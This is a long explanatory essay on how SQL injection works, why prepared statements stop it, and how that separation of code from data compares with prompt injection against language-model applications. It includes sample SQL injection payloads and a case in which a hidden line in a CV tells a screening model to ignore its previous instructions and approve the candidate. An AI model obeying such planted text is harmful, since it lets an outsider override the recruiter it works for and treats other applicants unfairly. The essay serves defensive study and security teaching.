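# Parameterised queries as a model for separating code from data, and why the model fails when an attacker writes the grammar

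## How text typed into a form becomes a database command

SQL injection is an attack on software that keeps its records in a database. The attacker types text into a form field, such as the box for a password, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers have known about the attack since the late 1990s and have a good remedy for it, the parameterised query, which fixes the structure of a command before any user's text arrives. Prompt injection, named in 2022, is a similar-looking attack on software that relies on language models, but it has no equally general remedy.

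### From the form to the query

SQL (Structured Query Language) dates from the 1970s and is the common language of relational databases, which store information in tables of rows and columns. A SQL command describes which rows somebody wants and leaves the work of finding them to the database. A shop might keep its customers in a table called accounts, with one row per customer and columns for the name and the password. The command

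```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='alice'
```

returns every column (that is the asterisk) of each row whose name column holds the text alice. The single quotes mark where a piece of text begins and ends. Without them the database would take alice for the name of a column.

The shop's customers never write SQL. They fill in a web page, and an application on the shop's server composes a query, which is a command that retrieves data, and sends it to the database. The easiest way to compose one is to glue strings together. The login page in Su and Wassermann's *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, a 2006 paper that gave the first formal definition of these attacks, works this way. Without the Java calls that fetch the form fields, the code comes down to one line:

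```
query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='" + name + "' AND password='" + pass + "'"
```

The programmer wrote everything between double quotes. The plus signs join those fixed pieces to name and pass, which stand for whatever the visitor typed. Suppose a customer enters alice and rosebud. The application then sends this:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='alice' AND password='rosebud'
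```

If some row matches on both counts, the database returns it and the application lets the visitor in. If no row matches, nothing comes back and the login fails. (Real systems store a scrambled form of the password. The example leaves that out.)

Now a visitor enters badguy as the name and, as the password, the characters `' OR 'a'='a`. The same line of code produces:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='badguy' AND password='' OR 'a'='a'
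```

The first quote mark in the visitor's password closes the string that the programmer had opened, so the database compares the stored password with an empty string. The next word, OR, is now outside the quotes, so the database treats it as an operator. The programmer's closing quote, which was meant to end the password, closes the last 'a' instead, and the whole command is valid SQL.

SQL groups AND more tightly than OR, according to Crunchy Data's *Lexical Structure*, a page from the manual for the PostgreSQL database. So the condition means "the name is badguy and the password is empty, or a equals a". Since a always equals a, every row matches, and the visitor gets in without knowing anybody's password.

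### Grammar and parse tree

Before a database can execute a query, it has to work out which characters belong together and what role each group plays. PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage* describes how that database does this. The query arrives as plain text. The lexer splits it into key words, names and other small units, and the parser checks their order against a set of grammar rules. If the order is valid, the parser builds a parse tree of clauses, operators and values, which the rest of the database works from; otherwise, the database returns an error.

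A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language. Five lines are enough for a toy version of the WHERE clause, cut down from a larger grammar in Su and Wassermann's paper:

```
where  ::=  WHERE cond
cond   ::=  cond OR term   |  term
term   ::=  term AND test  |  test
test   ::=  value = value
value  ::=  column  |  ' text '
```

The sign ::= means "may consist of", and the upright bar means "or". Words in lower case are placeholders: the first four and value each have a rule of their own, while column and text stand for any column name and any run of ordinary characters. To parse Alice's login, start at the top. A where is the word WHERE followed by a cond. Her query contains no OR, so the cond is a single term. That term splits at AND into two tests, and each test compares a column with a piece of text. Leaving out the intermediate steps, the tree looks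 like this:

```
WHERE
└── AND
    ├── name = 'alice'
    └── password = 'rosebud'
```

The second query obeys the same five rules, but it does contain an OR, and only the second line of the grammar has a place for one. The parser has to use that line first, which puts the OR above the AND:

```
WHERE
└── OR
    ├── AND
    │   ├── name = 'badguy'
    │   └── password = ''
    └── 'a' = 'a'
```

Alice's name and password each fill one slot at the tip of a branch, and any other name and password made of ordinary letters would give a tree of the same shape. The attacker's password instead supplies the end of one string, the operator at the top of the tree and most of a new comparison. Su and Wassermann use this difference to define an attack. They consider an input harmless if a single node of the tree covers exactly that input and is of a kind the programmer meant to allow. If an input fails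 this test and the query still parses, they call it an injection.

### One string, with no record of its authors

The database accepts the second query because nothing in the query marks it as wrong. PostgreSQL's parser uses only fixed rules of syntax, and it builds the tree before looking up whether a table called accounts exists. It also has no information about who typed the word OR.

Su and Wassermann put the point formally. They treat a web application as a function that takes the user's inputs and returns a query string

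q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₗ

where each piece is either a constant from the program or an input, possibly after some filtering. Joining the pieces erases the boundaries between them. A programmer could have typed the whole of the badguy query as a constant, for some odd purpose, and the database would have received exactly the same characters. Two different histories lead to one string, so no inspection of the string, however clever, can recover which history was the real one.

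Banning conditions that are always true would not help either. Su and Wassermann mention Bugzilla, a bug tracker that lets people save the conditional part of a query for later. Someone there might use an always-true condition simply to see all the bugs.

Harmless input can also break the joined string. When a customer called O'Brian tries to log in, the apostrophe closes the quotation after the O, leaving the rest of the surname outside it and causing a syntax error. The traditional fix is escaping, in which the application doubles each quote mark in the input, which is SQL's notation for a quote mark that belongs to the text. This prevents both O'Brian's error and the badguy login.

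Escaping doesn't stop every attack. In a second example from the same paper, a shop's page lists a customer's stored credit card numbers, filtered by card type, and the code escapes both the customer's name and the card type. If John picks card type 2, the page lists his cards of that type. But the card type is a number, and numbers in SQL are written without quotes. An attacker can add an OR and an always-true comparison after the 2 without needing to close a quotation, so escaping leaves the input unchanged and the page displays every card number in the database.

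Su and Wassermann's tool, SQLCHECK, wraps each input in a pair of markers before the application joins the strings, so the finished query still shows where each input begins and ends. It then parses the query with a grammar that permits markers only around complete units of an approved kind, and removes them before sending the query to the database. In tests on five web applications, each in two programming languages, it blocked all of roughly 37,000 attack requests and allowed all of some 7,600 legitimate ones, and it added about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from public advisories and were not designed to beat SQLCHECK. Su and Wassermann concede that an attacker could have searched for the marker strings, and they describe a fix. The results still support their diagnosis, because the same grammar that could not separate good queries from bad in an unmarked string could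 do so once the markers recorded which characters came from outside.

### Prompts

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or a piece of one. (A database's lexer also produces units called tokens, but it cuts them according to SQL's rules, whereas a model has a fixed vocabulary of chunks that pays no attention to any such grammar.) Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of university course notes, writes this as

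P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

or the probability of the nth token given all the tokens before it. The software around the model picks a token on the strength of these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Answers, summaries and computer programs all come out of this loop, one token at a time.

The text that the model starts from is the prompt. In a chat with one person the prompt may hold little besides that person's question. Applications usually assemble something longer, out of the developer's instructions and material from elsewhere: a web page, an email, a document that a stranger uploaded. A recruiter's screening tool might contain a line like this:

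```
prompt = "Score whether this CV meets our requirements. " + cv
```

It is built the same way as the login code. A developer wrote the part in quotation marks, an outsider supplied the rest, and a plus sign joins them into one sequence.

The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and written by David C, a technical director there. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A human reader can't see the sentence because it is, say, white on a white page, but the software that extracts text from the file passes it to the model with everything else. If the model then approves the candidate, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. This is prompt injection, in which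 text in a model's input makes it follow instructions from someone other than the person it works for. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond being able to send in a CV.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, as containing deliberately hidden text. They first searched for tiny, camouflaged or otherwise invisible text, then used a language model to classify whether the hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation. They estimate that about 86% of the flags were correct.

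More than nine in ten of the CVs in that 1% held only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, and no instructions. A Duke University news article, Kingery's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (2026), nevertheless describes them all as containing hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues count hidden keywords as prompt injection too. Under the narrower definition above, they are the more familiar problem of false claims in a place where the software expects claims. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening by language model was common. Going by the study's percentages, roughly 140 CVs, or about one in 1,400, contained actual instructions. Nobody knows whether those 140 worked, because the researchers had no hiring decisions to compare with and, for ethical reasons, did not try the attacks on a live system.

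An injected instruction can do only limited damage in a screening tool that just produces a score. But many applications now let a model act on what it reads, by sending email or making purchases, and there an injected instruction can trigger anything the application can do. Neil Gong, who co-wrote the CV study, told Kingery that if any part of a prompt comes from an untrusted source, an attacker "can manipulate the whole prompt".

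Databases once looked about as exposed. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare in websites. It persists in software at large, and the MITRE Corporation's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses still ranked it second. In March 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw, long after the fix had become common knowledge. The fix, prepared statements, works where developers apply it. Prepared statements give the database the programmer's template to parse before any of the user's values arrive.

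David C thinks it is a mistake to expect the same for language models. Yet constrained decoding strongly resembles the database remedy. It blocks every token that would break a given grammar, so the model's output, at least, has a structure that someone fixed in advance. Can it do for prompt injection what prepared statements did for SQL injection, and does the answer change if the attacker wrote the grammar?

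## How a prepared statement keeps data out of the query's structure

The login code joined the programmer's text and the visitor's text into one string. With a prepared statement the application never joins them. It sends the database a template, which is the fixed text of the query with marked places where values will go, and it sends the values in a different message. For the login page the template is:

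```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name=$1 AND password=$2
```

Here $1 and $2 are placeholders. They have no quote marks around them because the template contains no text whose start and end need marking. The programmer writes this line once, as a constant, and it stays the same whether the user is Alice or badguy.

Databases differ in how they receive the query and its data. PostgreSQL is a good example because its manual describes its method down to the byte. Under the simple query protocol, an application sends a string of SQL, which the server parses and immediately executes. The extended query protocol, as PostgreSQL's *Overview* explains, splits this work into separate parse, bind and execute steps.

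### Parse, bind, execute

Each step has its own message, which starts with one byte for its type and four bytes for its length. The type determines which fields follow. PostgreSQL's *Message Formats* lists each message's fields in order.

The Parse message carries the template. Its first field is a name for the prepared statement that the server will create, which the application can leave blank if it needs the statement only once. Then come the SQL text, placeholders included, and optionally the data types of the parameters. There is no field for the values themselves. The server parses the text, checks that the tables and columns exist, and keeps the result, which is the prepared statement. For the login template, the condition has this parse tree:

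```
WHERE
└── AND
    ├── name = $1
    └── password = $2
```

If the application gave no data types, the server infers them. The query compares $1 with the name column, so the server gives $1 that column's type.

The Bind message names the prepared statement, gives the number of values, and then lists each value as a four-byte length followed by that many bytes. A length of −1 stands for NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, and no bytes follow it. The number of values must match the number of placeholders. If the message is valid, the server creates a portal, PostgreSQL's name for a statement with its values filled in and ready to run.

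The Execute message contains the name of the portal and the maximum number of rows to return, where zero means all of them. It has no field for SQL or values. The server runs the portal and sends back the rows.

Programmers rarely handle these messages themselves. In libpq, PostgreSQL's library for C programs, one function takes the template and a list of values and handles the messages. According to PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions*, its main advantage is that it spares programmers "tedious and error-prone quoting and escaping". Two other functions prepare and execute a statement separately, so an application can prepare it once and run it many times with different values. The server then doesn't have to parse the same text each time.

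The values can affect the query's plan, which is the method for finding the rows, such as reading the whole table or consulting an index. PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* notes that the server usually plans a query when it processes the Bind message, before the query runs. But the planner starts from a finished tree and chooses among ways of computing the same answer, so a strange value might slow the query without changing its structure.

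### The hostile login with bound values

Suppose the visitor again enters badguy as the name and `' OR 'a'='a` as the password. The application sends the same Parse message that it would send for Alice. Its Bind message, with the numbers written out in ordinary digits, looks like this:

```
B                     type of message: Bind
37                    length in bytes, not counting the type
(blank)               name of the portal
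(blank)               name of the prepared statement
0                     format codes (none, so all values are text)
2                     number of values
6     badguy          first value
11    ' OR 'a'='a     second value
0                     format codes for the results
```

The client library counts the bytes in the password the visitor typed and sends that count ahead of it. The server reads the count, 11 in this case, and takes the next eleven bytes as the password, so no character inside the password can end it early. In a query built by joining strings, a quote mark ends the password, and a visitor can type one.

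The library must count the bytes correctly. If it sent a number that was too small, the server would read the leftover bytes as the next field of the message. When the few people who maintain client libraries get this right, everyone who writes queries benefits, whereas escaping by hand relies on every programmer remembering to do it in every query.

The server now has eleven bytes and must turn them into a value. It doesn't use the SQL parser for this. Each data type has an input function, which converts text into the database's own representation of that type. The input function for text accepts quote marks, spaces and the letters O and R as characters like any others. It has no rule that would make an operator out of them. The parser, which does have such a rule, finished its work on the template before the password arrived. So the database fills in the tree without changing its shape:

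```
WHERE
└── AND
    ├── name = [badguy]
    └── password = [' OR 'a'='a]
```

The square brackets only show where each value begins and ends. The database looks for a row whose name is badguy and whose password is that eleven-character string. It finds none, so the login fails. If badguy had an account and had chosen this password, the login would succeed, as it should. Mr O'Brian can also log in without anyone having to double the apostrophe in his name.

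Binding also fixes the credit card page from Su and Wassermann's paper, where escaping did nothing. With a placeholder for the card type, the server infers that the value must be an integer and passes it to the integer input function. Input such as `2 OR 1=1` is not an integer, so the server returns an error and no card numbers.

An application can lose this protection while still using prepared statements. PostgreSQL also lets applications create and run them with the SQL commands PREPARE and EXECUTE, but the values are then part of the EXECUTE command's text. If an application builds that text by joining strings, it is vulnerable to SQL injection again, because the parser reads the values along with the rest of the command.

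### One statement per Parse message

Under the simple protocol, one string may hold several SQL commands separated by semicolons, but a Parse message may hold only one, and the server reports a syntax error if it finds a second. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the limit exists because allowing several commands in a prepared statement would complicate the protocol too much, not for security. The libpq documentation adds that the limit has some use "as an extra defense against SQL-injection attacks".

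The extra defence matters when a programmer makes a mistake with the template. *SQL Injection*, a page in the manual for the web programming language PHP, describes a product list that spreads over several pages. The link to each page contains the number of products to skip, and the application pastes this number straight into its query. An attacker adds a semicolon and a second command to the link, and creates an administrator's account in the database. If the application had sent this query text in a Parse message, the server would have refused it.

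The limit doesn't stop the badguy login, though, because that attack changes the condition of a single statement. The server would accept that statement in a Parse message if the programmer had inserted the password directly into the template. The PHP manual gives another single-statement example, in which an attacker uses SQL's UNION operator to add a list of passwords to the results of a product search. So the limit makes some mistakes less harmful, especially those that would let an attacker delete or add data. If the template is a constant, the limit makes no difference to what a visitor can do, because the server already treats a semicolon in a bound value as data.

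### Escaping depends on two programs reading alike

Escaping leaves the value inside the command. One program doubles the quote marks, and another later looks for the quote mark that ends the string. The two programs must agree on what counts as a quote mark, whether a backslash has a special meaning, and how bytes group into characters. Different people often wrote them, sometimes decades apart.

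The PHP manual recommends binding, but for database libraries that can't bind values, it suggests escaping with the function made for that database. It warns against general-purpose functions such as addslashes, which puts a backslash before each quote mark. addslashes is useful only in narrow settings, such as a MySQL database with a single-byte character set and a certain server option switched off.

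Even an escaping function written for a specific database can fail. On 13 February 2025 the PostgreSQL project announced a flaw, CVE-2025-1094, in four of libpq's own escaping functions. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity and lists every version then supported, 13 to 17, as affected.

The escaping functions did not fully check for invalid byte sequences. In UTF-8, the most common character encoding, each character takes one to four bytes, and some sequences of bytes don't form a character at all. PostgreSQL's *Release 17.3* (2025) explains that text sent directly to the server was safe, because the server checks the encoding itself. But some applications pass their SQL to psql, the program in which administrators type commands to PostgreSQL, and psql did not check carefully. Given certain invalid bytes, psql could end a string where the escaping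 function had not detected an end.

Besides SQL, psql accepts its own commands, one of which runs operating system commands. An attacker who got out of the string could therefore take over the machine running psql.

According to Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), Stephen Fewer, a researcher at the security company, found the PostgreSQL flaw while studying a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote support software that attackers had already used. In every scenario that Rapid7 tested, an attack that ran code through the BeyondTrust vulnerability also had to use the PostgreSQL flaw. BeyondTrust's December 2024 patch blocked both, but the cause remained in PostgreSQL, and Fewer reported it on 27 January 2025. Rapid7 attributes the flaw to the assumption that untrusted input is harmless once PostgreSQL's own routines have escaped it. Most programmers would have assumed this, because they had used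 the official functions and the output was safe for the program it was meant for.

The repaired functions check the encoding of their input. If it is invalid, they report an error where possible and otherwise alter the text so that the server will reject it. According to the release notes, the fix works only if the escaping function, the server and any program in between agree on the character encoding. The same advisory covers a second injection route, in PostgreSQL's command-line tools, which existed only when the client used the Big5 encoding for Chinese and the server used one of two other encodings.

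The first repair also had a bug. A week later the project released a second round of updates, and PostgreSQL's *Release 14.17* (2025) reports "one serious oversight" in the first. Two of the functions accept a length, so that an application can escape only the first part of a string. After the repair, these functions ignored the length and read on to the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. This could put unwanted text into the query and, in rare cases, crash the program.

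Quote marks in a bound value don't need escaping. The server may still reject a value with an invalid encoding, but no program scans the value to find where it ends, so a misread byte can't end a string early and cause the server to parse the rest as SQL.

### Emulated prepared statements

In some systems a programmer can follow all the advice on prepared statements and still end up with escaping. PHP programs often connect to databases through a library called PDO (PHP Data Objects). The programmer calls `prepare` with a template that has question marks as placeholders, then calls `execute` with the values. PHP's *MySQL PDO Driver (PDO_MYSQL)* states that the driver "uses emulated prepares by default". PDO escapes each value, puts it in quote marks, substitutes it for the question mark, and sends MySQL one finished string of SQL instead of sending the template and the values separately.

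Server logs in a bug report filed with PHP (2009) show the difference. The person who filed it ran similar queries through PDO and through mysqli, another PHP library, and looked at what MySQL had recorded:

```
PDO       Query      select * from tt where a = '1'
mysqli    Prepare    select * from tt where a = ?
          Execute    select * from tt where a = 5
```

(MySQL fills in the value on the last line to make the log easier to read. The execute message itself carries the value without the SQL.) A PHP developer replied that PDO's behaviour was intentional, because MySQL's interface for prepared statements wasn't quite ready when PDO was written. Emulation has remained the default. Matteo Beccati, who later rewrote part of this code, wrote "alas" when he mentioned the default in a message to PHP's developers (Beccati 2024).

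To write values into a template, PDO first has to find the placeholders. A question mark can be a placeholder, but it can also occur inside quoted text, a quoted column name or a programmer's comment, where PDO must leave it alone. PDO therefore has its own SQL parser. Beccati (2024) points out in *PDO Driver specific SQL parsers* that this parser needs to recognise only quoted text, quoted names and comments. But these are the parts where a mistake is dangerous, because they determine what is text and what is SQL.

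For most of its history, PDO used one parser, modelled on MySQL, for every database. In MySQL, a backslash before a quote mark makes the mark part of the text. In standard SQL, which PostgreSQL and several others follow, a backslash is an ordinary character. PDO therefore misparsed some valid queries, and programmers reported bugs in which it detected placeholders that weren't there. PHP 8.4 adopted Beccati's proposal to give MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQLite a parser each. The new parsers still don't handle every server configuration. For instance, MySQL has a setting that turns off the special meaning of the backslash, and PDO's parser can't account for it. Beccati notes that each driver would need several parsers to cover every combination of settings, and would have to track which one applied.

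Emulation also makes queries depend on escaping functions again. NVD's *CVE-2025-14180* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, describes how PHP could crash when an application used PostgreSQL with emulation switched on. If a value contained an invalid character sequence, one of the four libpq functions from the February advisory could return nothing, and PDO did not handle that case. An attacker could use the crash to interrupt a service, but not to run SQL.

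### How PDO turned a bound value into SQL

In July 2025 Adam Kues, a security researcher at Searchlight Cyber writing as hashkitten (2025), showed in *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* that PDO's second parser could make injection possible. He had built the problem into a puzzle for a hacking competition, where only one team solved it. The puzzle's code looked safe because it escaped everything it should have and used PDO's prepared statements.

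One of Kues's examples lets the visitor choose which column of a table to display. SQL doesn't allow a placeholder for a column name, so the programmer has to write the visitor's choice into the template, correctly escaped. The visitor also supplies a name to search for, which is an ordinary bound value. MySQL would read the resulting template correctly, so the worst a visitor could do is ask for a column that doesn't exist and get an error.

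But PDO parses the template first, and certain input caused its parser to misidentify where the column name began and ended. PDO then treated a character inside the visitor's column name as a placeholder and inserted the visitor's other value there, escaped for a quoted string. MySQL was still reading a column name, where different rules apply, so it parsed part of the value as SQL. The visitor could then read other tables in the database.

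The attack needs untrusted text in the template and a disagreement between the two parsers. If the template is constant, a visitor can't confuse PDO's parser, and Kues agrees that ordinary code of this kind is safe even with emulation on. But many applications use templates that aren't constant. Kues notes that libraries built on PDO often insert escaped column names into templates, and the programmer may never see the finished template.

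Older versions of PHP are easier to attack. Before version 8.4, PDO's parser did not recognise MySQL's way of quoting column names. With PostgreSQL, if a programmer had switched emulation on, even careful code could be vulnerable, because an attack could start from a value that the programmer had escaped with PDO's own function before placing it in the template.

PDO's handling of query text has since caused at least one more injection flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14179* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in PDO's driver for the Firebird database. The driver copied each query piece by piece while preparing it, and sometimes dropped the closing quote mark from a piece of text. The database then read the SQL that followed as more of the text. Again, PDO's own function had escaped the values at risk. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on the older of the two severity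 scales that INCIBE uses. PHP fixed it in four release series, including 8.3, which still has the single shared parser.

Kues advises developers to "never mix manually constructed SQL fragments and bindings when using PDO emulation". Switching emulation off also removes the problem, because PDO then uses MySQL's native prepared statements. MySQL's parser alone decides what is a placeholder, and the value arrives afterwards. This takes a single setting, but it can change how an application behaves. TYPO3, a system for managing websites, made native preparation its default for MySQL. TYPO3's *Use prepared statements for pdo_mysql per default* explains that numbers from the database now reach PHP as numbers instead of as text. Code that relied on the old form may need changes, and TYPO3 lets developers turn emulation back on.

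Native preparation stops the bound value from changing the query's structure, but it has no effect on text already in the template. In Kues's example, the visitor still chooses the column, and MySQL will return any column of that table whose name the visitor can guess.

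## What the guarantee says and what it assumes

A bound password can't turn into an operator. The login example makes that plausible, but a guarantee has to cover every query and every input, so it needs a definition of an attack. Su and Wassermann supplied one, and other researchers have since found inputs that it misclassifies. A native prepared statement satisfies both Su and Wassermann's definition and the main alternative, but the guarantee is useful only if someone trustworthy wrote the template.

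### Permitted forms

A grammar has two kinds of symbols. Terminals, such as WHERE and =, appear in the finished query. Non-terminals, such as cond and test in the toy grammar for the WHERE clause, are placeholders with rules of their own. Su and Wassermann have the programmer choose a set U of these symbols, which are the forms that user input may take. An input is a valid syntactic form if some node of the query's parse tree carries a symbol from U and has exactly that input as its leaves, with nothing missing and nothing extra. A query is a command injection attack if

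1. it has a valid parse tree, and
2. at least one of the user's inputs appears in it and is not a valid syntactic form there.

The first clause excludes gibberish, which the database would reject anyway. The word "there" matters in the second clause because the characters `DROP TABLE employee` are a command in one query and harmless quoted text in another.

For the login page, U needs only one member, text. The name alice is everything under one text node, so it passes. No node has exactly the badguy password as its leaves, so that input would count as an attack even if U contained every symbol in the grammar. Su and Wassermann say that even with a U that permissive, an attacker whose input lands in a comparison can at most change how many rows the query returns, and can't modify the database or retrieve columns the programmer didn't list.

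Programmers may want a larger U; Bugzilla, for example, would need one that includes `cond` for its saved conditions. The definition also rules out some code a programmer might write in good faith. For example, a template might end in `WHERE col` and leave the user to supply `> 5`. In a typical grammar, a comparison node has three children (the column, the operator and the number), and no node covers just the last two, so every such query that parses is an attack by definition. Su and Wassermann had never come across a real program like this.

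SQLCHECK builds its grammar for marked queries by adding rules to the SQL grammar for each symbol in U. Su and Wassermann prove that the enlarged grammar accepts a marked query exactly when the unmarked query is valid SQL and is not an attack. Given the proof, SQLCHECK's perfect score in the tests mainly confirms that they wrote the program correctly. The score is also some evidence for the definition, since other researchers supplied the attacks and each one had worked on the unprotected applications. But the test used a single U, consisting of literals, names and arithmetic expressions, for all five applications, and it could not reveal attacks missing from the list.

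### Code and values

In 2012 Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, argued that changes to the parse tree are the wrong thing to look for. One of their examples is an application that looks up a bank balance by PIN and pastes the PIN into the query without quotes. A visitor types `exit()`, and the query becomes:

```
SELECT balance FROM acct WHERE pin=exit()
```

The visitor's characters are exactly the leaves of a single node, a function call. If U allows function calls, the query passes and the database runs the visitor's chosen function, which could shut it down. In another example, the visitor types a comparison between a number and one of the database's variables. Each answer narrows the variable's possible range, so a series of such queries can reveal its value.

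Ray and Ligatti acknowledge that a smaller U would catch both, but they doubt that an engineer would know which symbols to leave out. Some symbols can be either data or code. An integer, for example, is data when a query compares it with a PIN, but code when it sets the width of a column. Allowing names, as the U in the SQLCHECK test did, is also risky. If a visitor types the word `password` where the programmer expected an unquoted value, the condition can become `password=password`, which is true of every row that has a password.

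The older definition also flags harmless queries. Suppose an application asks for a file name and an extension, joins them with a dot, and puts quotes around the result. With f and e as the inputs, it produces:

```
SELECT * FROM properties WHERE filename='f.e'
```

The tree has a node for the whole string but none for f alone or e alone. The query therefore counts as an attack under any choice of U, even though the user supplied only two parts of a name.

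Ray and Ligatti look instead at what the database does with each character. A value is a term that needs no further computation, such as 7, 'alice' or TRUE. It is closed if it contains no variables for the database to look up. A character in a query is noncode if it belongs to a closed value, and otherwise it is code. Characters that the application copied from an untrusted source are tainted. A query q then contains a code injection if

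there is a position i in q such that tainted(i) and code(i).

The database has to run `exit()`, so all six characters are code. An injected column name is also code, because the database must look up the column's content for each row. The letters f and e lie inside a finished string, so they are noncode, and the file query is harmless. The badguy password still counts as an attack because its OR and equals sign are code.

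This definition does not consider the programmer's intent, so phpMyAdmin, a tool in which people type their own database commands, produces code injections in normal use. Ray and Ligatti accept this consequence and compare it to memory safety, where a violation still counts even if a programmer committed it on purpose to save time. *Diglossia* describes a detection tool that uses the definition to recognise code in SQL and NoSQL queries. Whitelaw (2015), in *Precise Detection of Injection Attacks on Concrete Systems*, applied a refined version to Android applications and the Linux shell Bash. In this version, injected symbols may only insert or expand noncode tokens.

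### Copying input verbatim

The same paper contains a theorem about applications that paste input into queries. Suppose an application always outputs

q = before + input + after

where the two outer parts don't depend on this input, and suppose at least one non-empty input gives a valid query. Then there is also an input that gives a valid query containing injected code. The theorem concerns a simplified version of SQL, but Ray and Ligatti argue that the method of proof is general.

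The proof starts from the valid query. If the input already supplies code, the proof is complete. Otherwise the input must be part of a closed value, which can be a string, a number or a keyword such as TRUE. For each kind of value, Ray and Ligatti construct an input that completes the value, adds an operator and another term, and then starts a new value for the leftover text to finish. They choose the new pieces so that the whole expression has the same type as the old value, which keeps the query valid.

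An application that escapes its input, or rejects some inputs, is not copying verbatim, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its safety depends on how good its checks are, which is hard to establish. Ray and Ligatti prove that no tool can always determine from an application's source code whether a given input will cause an injection. Observing only the application's inputs and outputs isn't enough either. They describe a program that reads each character of the input and outputs the matching character from its own constants. It behaves exactly like a program that copies its input, but by their definition only the copying program injects anything.

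Detecting injections precisely therefore requires tracking individual characters through the running application. Earlier researchers had measured slowdowns of thousands of percent for such tracking. SQLCHECK's markers add much less overhead but are less precise, and because they are visible to the application, they may alter its behaviour. Prepared statements don't require tracking characters, because the application passes the query and the data separately from the start.

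### Bound values under both definitions

Both definitions describe a finished query string, but a natively bound value never becomes part of one. We can apply them by putting each value in its placeholder's position in the template's parse tree.

The placeholder is a single leaf and the value fills all of it, so the query satisfies Su and Wassermann's definition with a U that contains only literals. They describe bind variables as placeholders whose contents the database always treats as literals. They add that bind variables can't serve an application like Bugzilla, which needs to insert whole conditions.

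The query also satisfies Ray and Ligatti's definition, because an input function turns the visitor's bytes into a string or an integer before the query runs. Both are closed values, so none of the visitor's characters is code. If a visitor sends `exit()` for a text column, the database compares the column with that six-character string.

Even the file name stops being a point of disagreement. The programmer can bind the name and the extension separately and have the database join them, using SQL's operator for joining text:

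```
SELECT * FROM properties WHERE filename = $1 || '.' || $2
```

Each input now has its own node. The application may still copy both inputs verbatim, but into the Bind message rather than the query, so the theorem about verbatim copying doesn't apply.

Thielecke (2016) explains in *Command injection attacks, continuations, and the Lambek calculus* that injection attacks in general need fragments of raw text that a program has yet to parse. *Formal Analysis of Vulnerabilities of Web Applications Based on SQL Injection* (2016) treats prepared statements as immune to SQL injection "if properly implemented".

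### The guarantee as a formula

For a template T and any data d and d′ that the server accepts,

structure(T, d) = structure(T, d′).

Here structure(T, d) means the parse tree of the query the server runs, with each bound value replaced by the name of its placeholder. The guarantee is limited to data "that the server accepts" because some data, such as letters for an integer column, causes an error instead of a result.

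The guarantee holds because the server parses T without using the data d, so structure(T, d) = parse(T), which does not depend on d. The login code that joins strings has no such guarantee, because its parse tree has AND at the top for Alice and OR for badguy.

The formula allows the query's results to vary with the untrusted input. Buro and Mastroeni, in *Abstract Code Injection*, begin with a stronger property called non-interference, under which changing that input makes no observable difference. They reject it as too strong because a query has to depend on what the user asks for. A login page, for example, has to respond differently to correct and incorrect passwords.

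Ray and Ligatti consider a property closer to the formula, which requires an application to produce the same code whenever its trusted inputs are the same, whatever the untrusted ones may be. This too would forbid some reasonable programs. For example, a bank's web page might let customers choose a currency, and add a multiplication by the exchange rate to the query only if the customer picks a foreign one. With prepared statements, the programmer can write two templates and use the customer's choice to select between them. The formula holds for each template separately. The customer influences which tree the database uses, but can only choose between two that the programmer wrote.

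Now suppose that the template itself depends on something the attacker controls. Call the attacker's contribution a and the resulting template T(a). For every a,

structure(T(a), d) = structure(T(a), d′).

The equation is still true, but it protects nothing, because both sides contain the same a and so it places no limit on how the tree changes when the attacker replaces a. If a programmer pastes badguy's password into the login template and binds only the name, the server parses the injected OR as part of the template and keeps it there for every name anyone sends. An attacker who writes the whole template can leave out the placeholders, which makes the equation trivially true because there is no data to vary.

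Su and Wassermann state explicitly that their definition assumes the parts of a query that come from constant strings "represent the programmer's intentions". A command that deletes a needed table is not an attack under this definition if the programmer put it there by mistake. They defend the assumption on the practical grounds that programmers rarely write a formal specification of what their code should do, so the code has to serve as the specification, and that almost nobody working on SQL injection had questioned the constant parts of queries. The assumption is reasonable for a web application whose own programmers wrote the constants, but their defence gives no reason to trust a template from anyone else.

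Ray and Ligatti don't rely on the programmer's intentions, but they still need to know which characters are untrusted. A tool that tracked an attacker's template from its source would treat every operator in it as tainted code and could reject the query. But the Parse message sent to a database has a field for the SQL text and none for who wrote it, so the server prepares an attacker's template just as it would the programmer's.

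### Three conditions

The protection that prepared statements give depends on three conditions:

1. A trusted author wrote the template.
2. The data reaches the server through a separate channel.
3. One parser decides the structure.

Without a trusted author, the formula can hold even while the attacker controls the query. The separate channel and the single parser make the formula true, because the proof relies on the server parsing only T to get the tree.

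*Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*, by Alata and Gimenez, bears on whether a better query language could do without the separate channel. They study templates with blanks into which an application pastes outside text. They assume the programmer has an intent for each blank, such as "a string goes here", and call an input unexpected if the grammar accepts the filled template but the input doesn't fit that intent.

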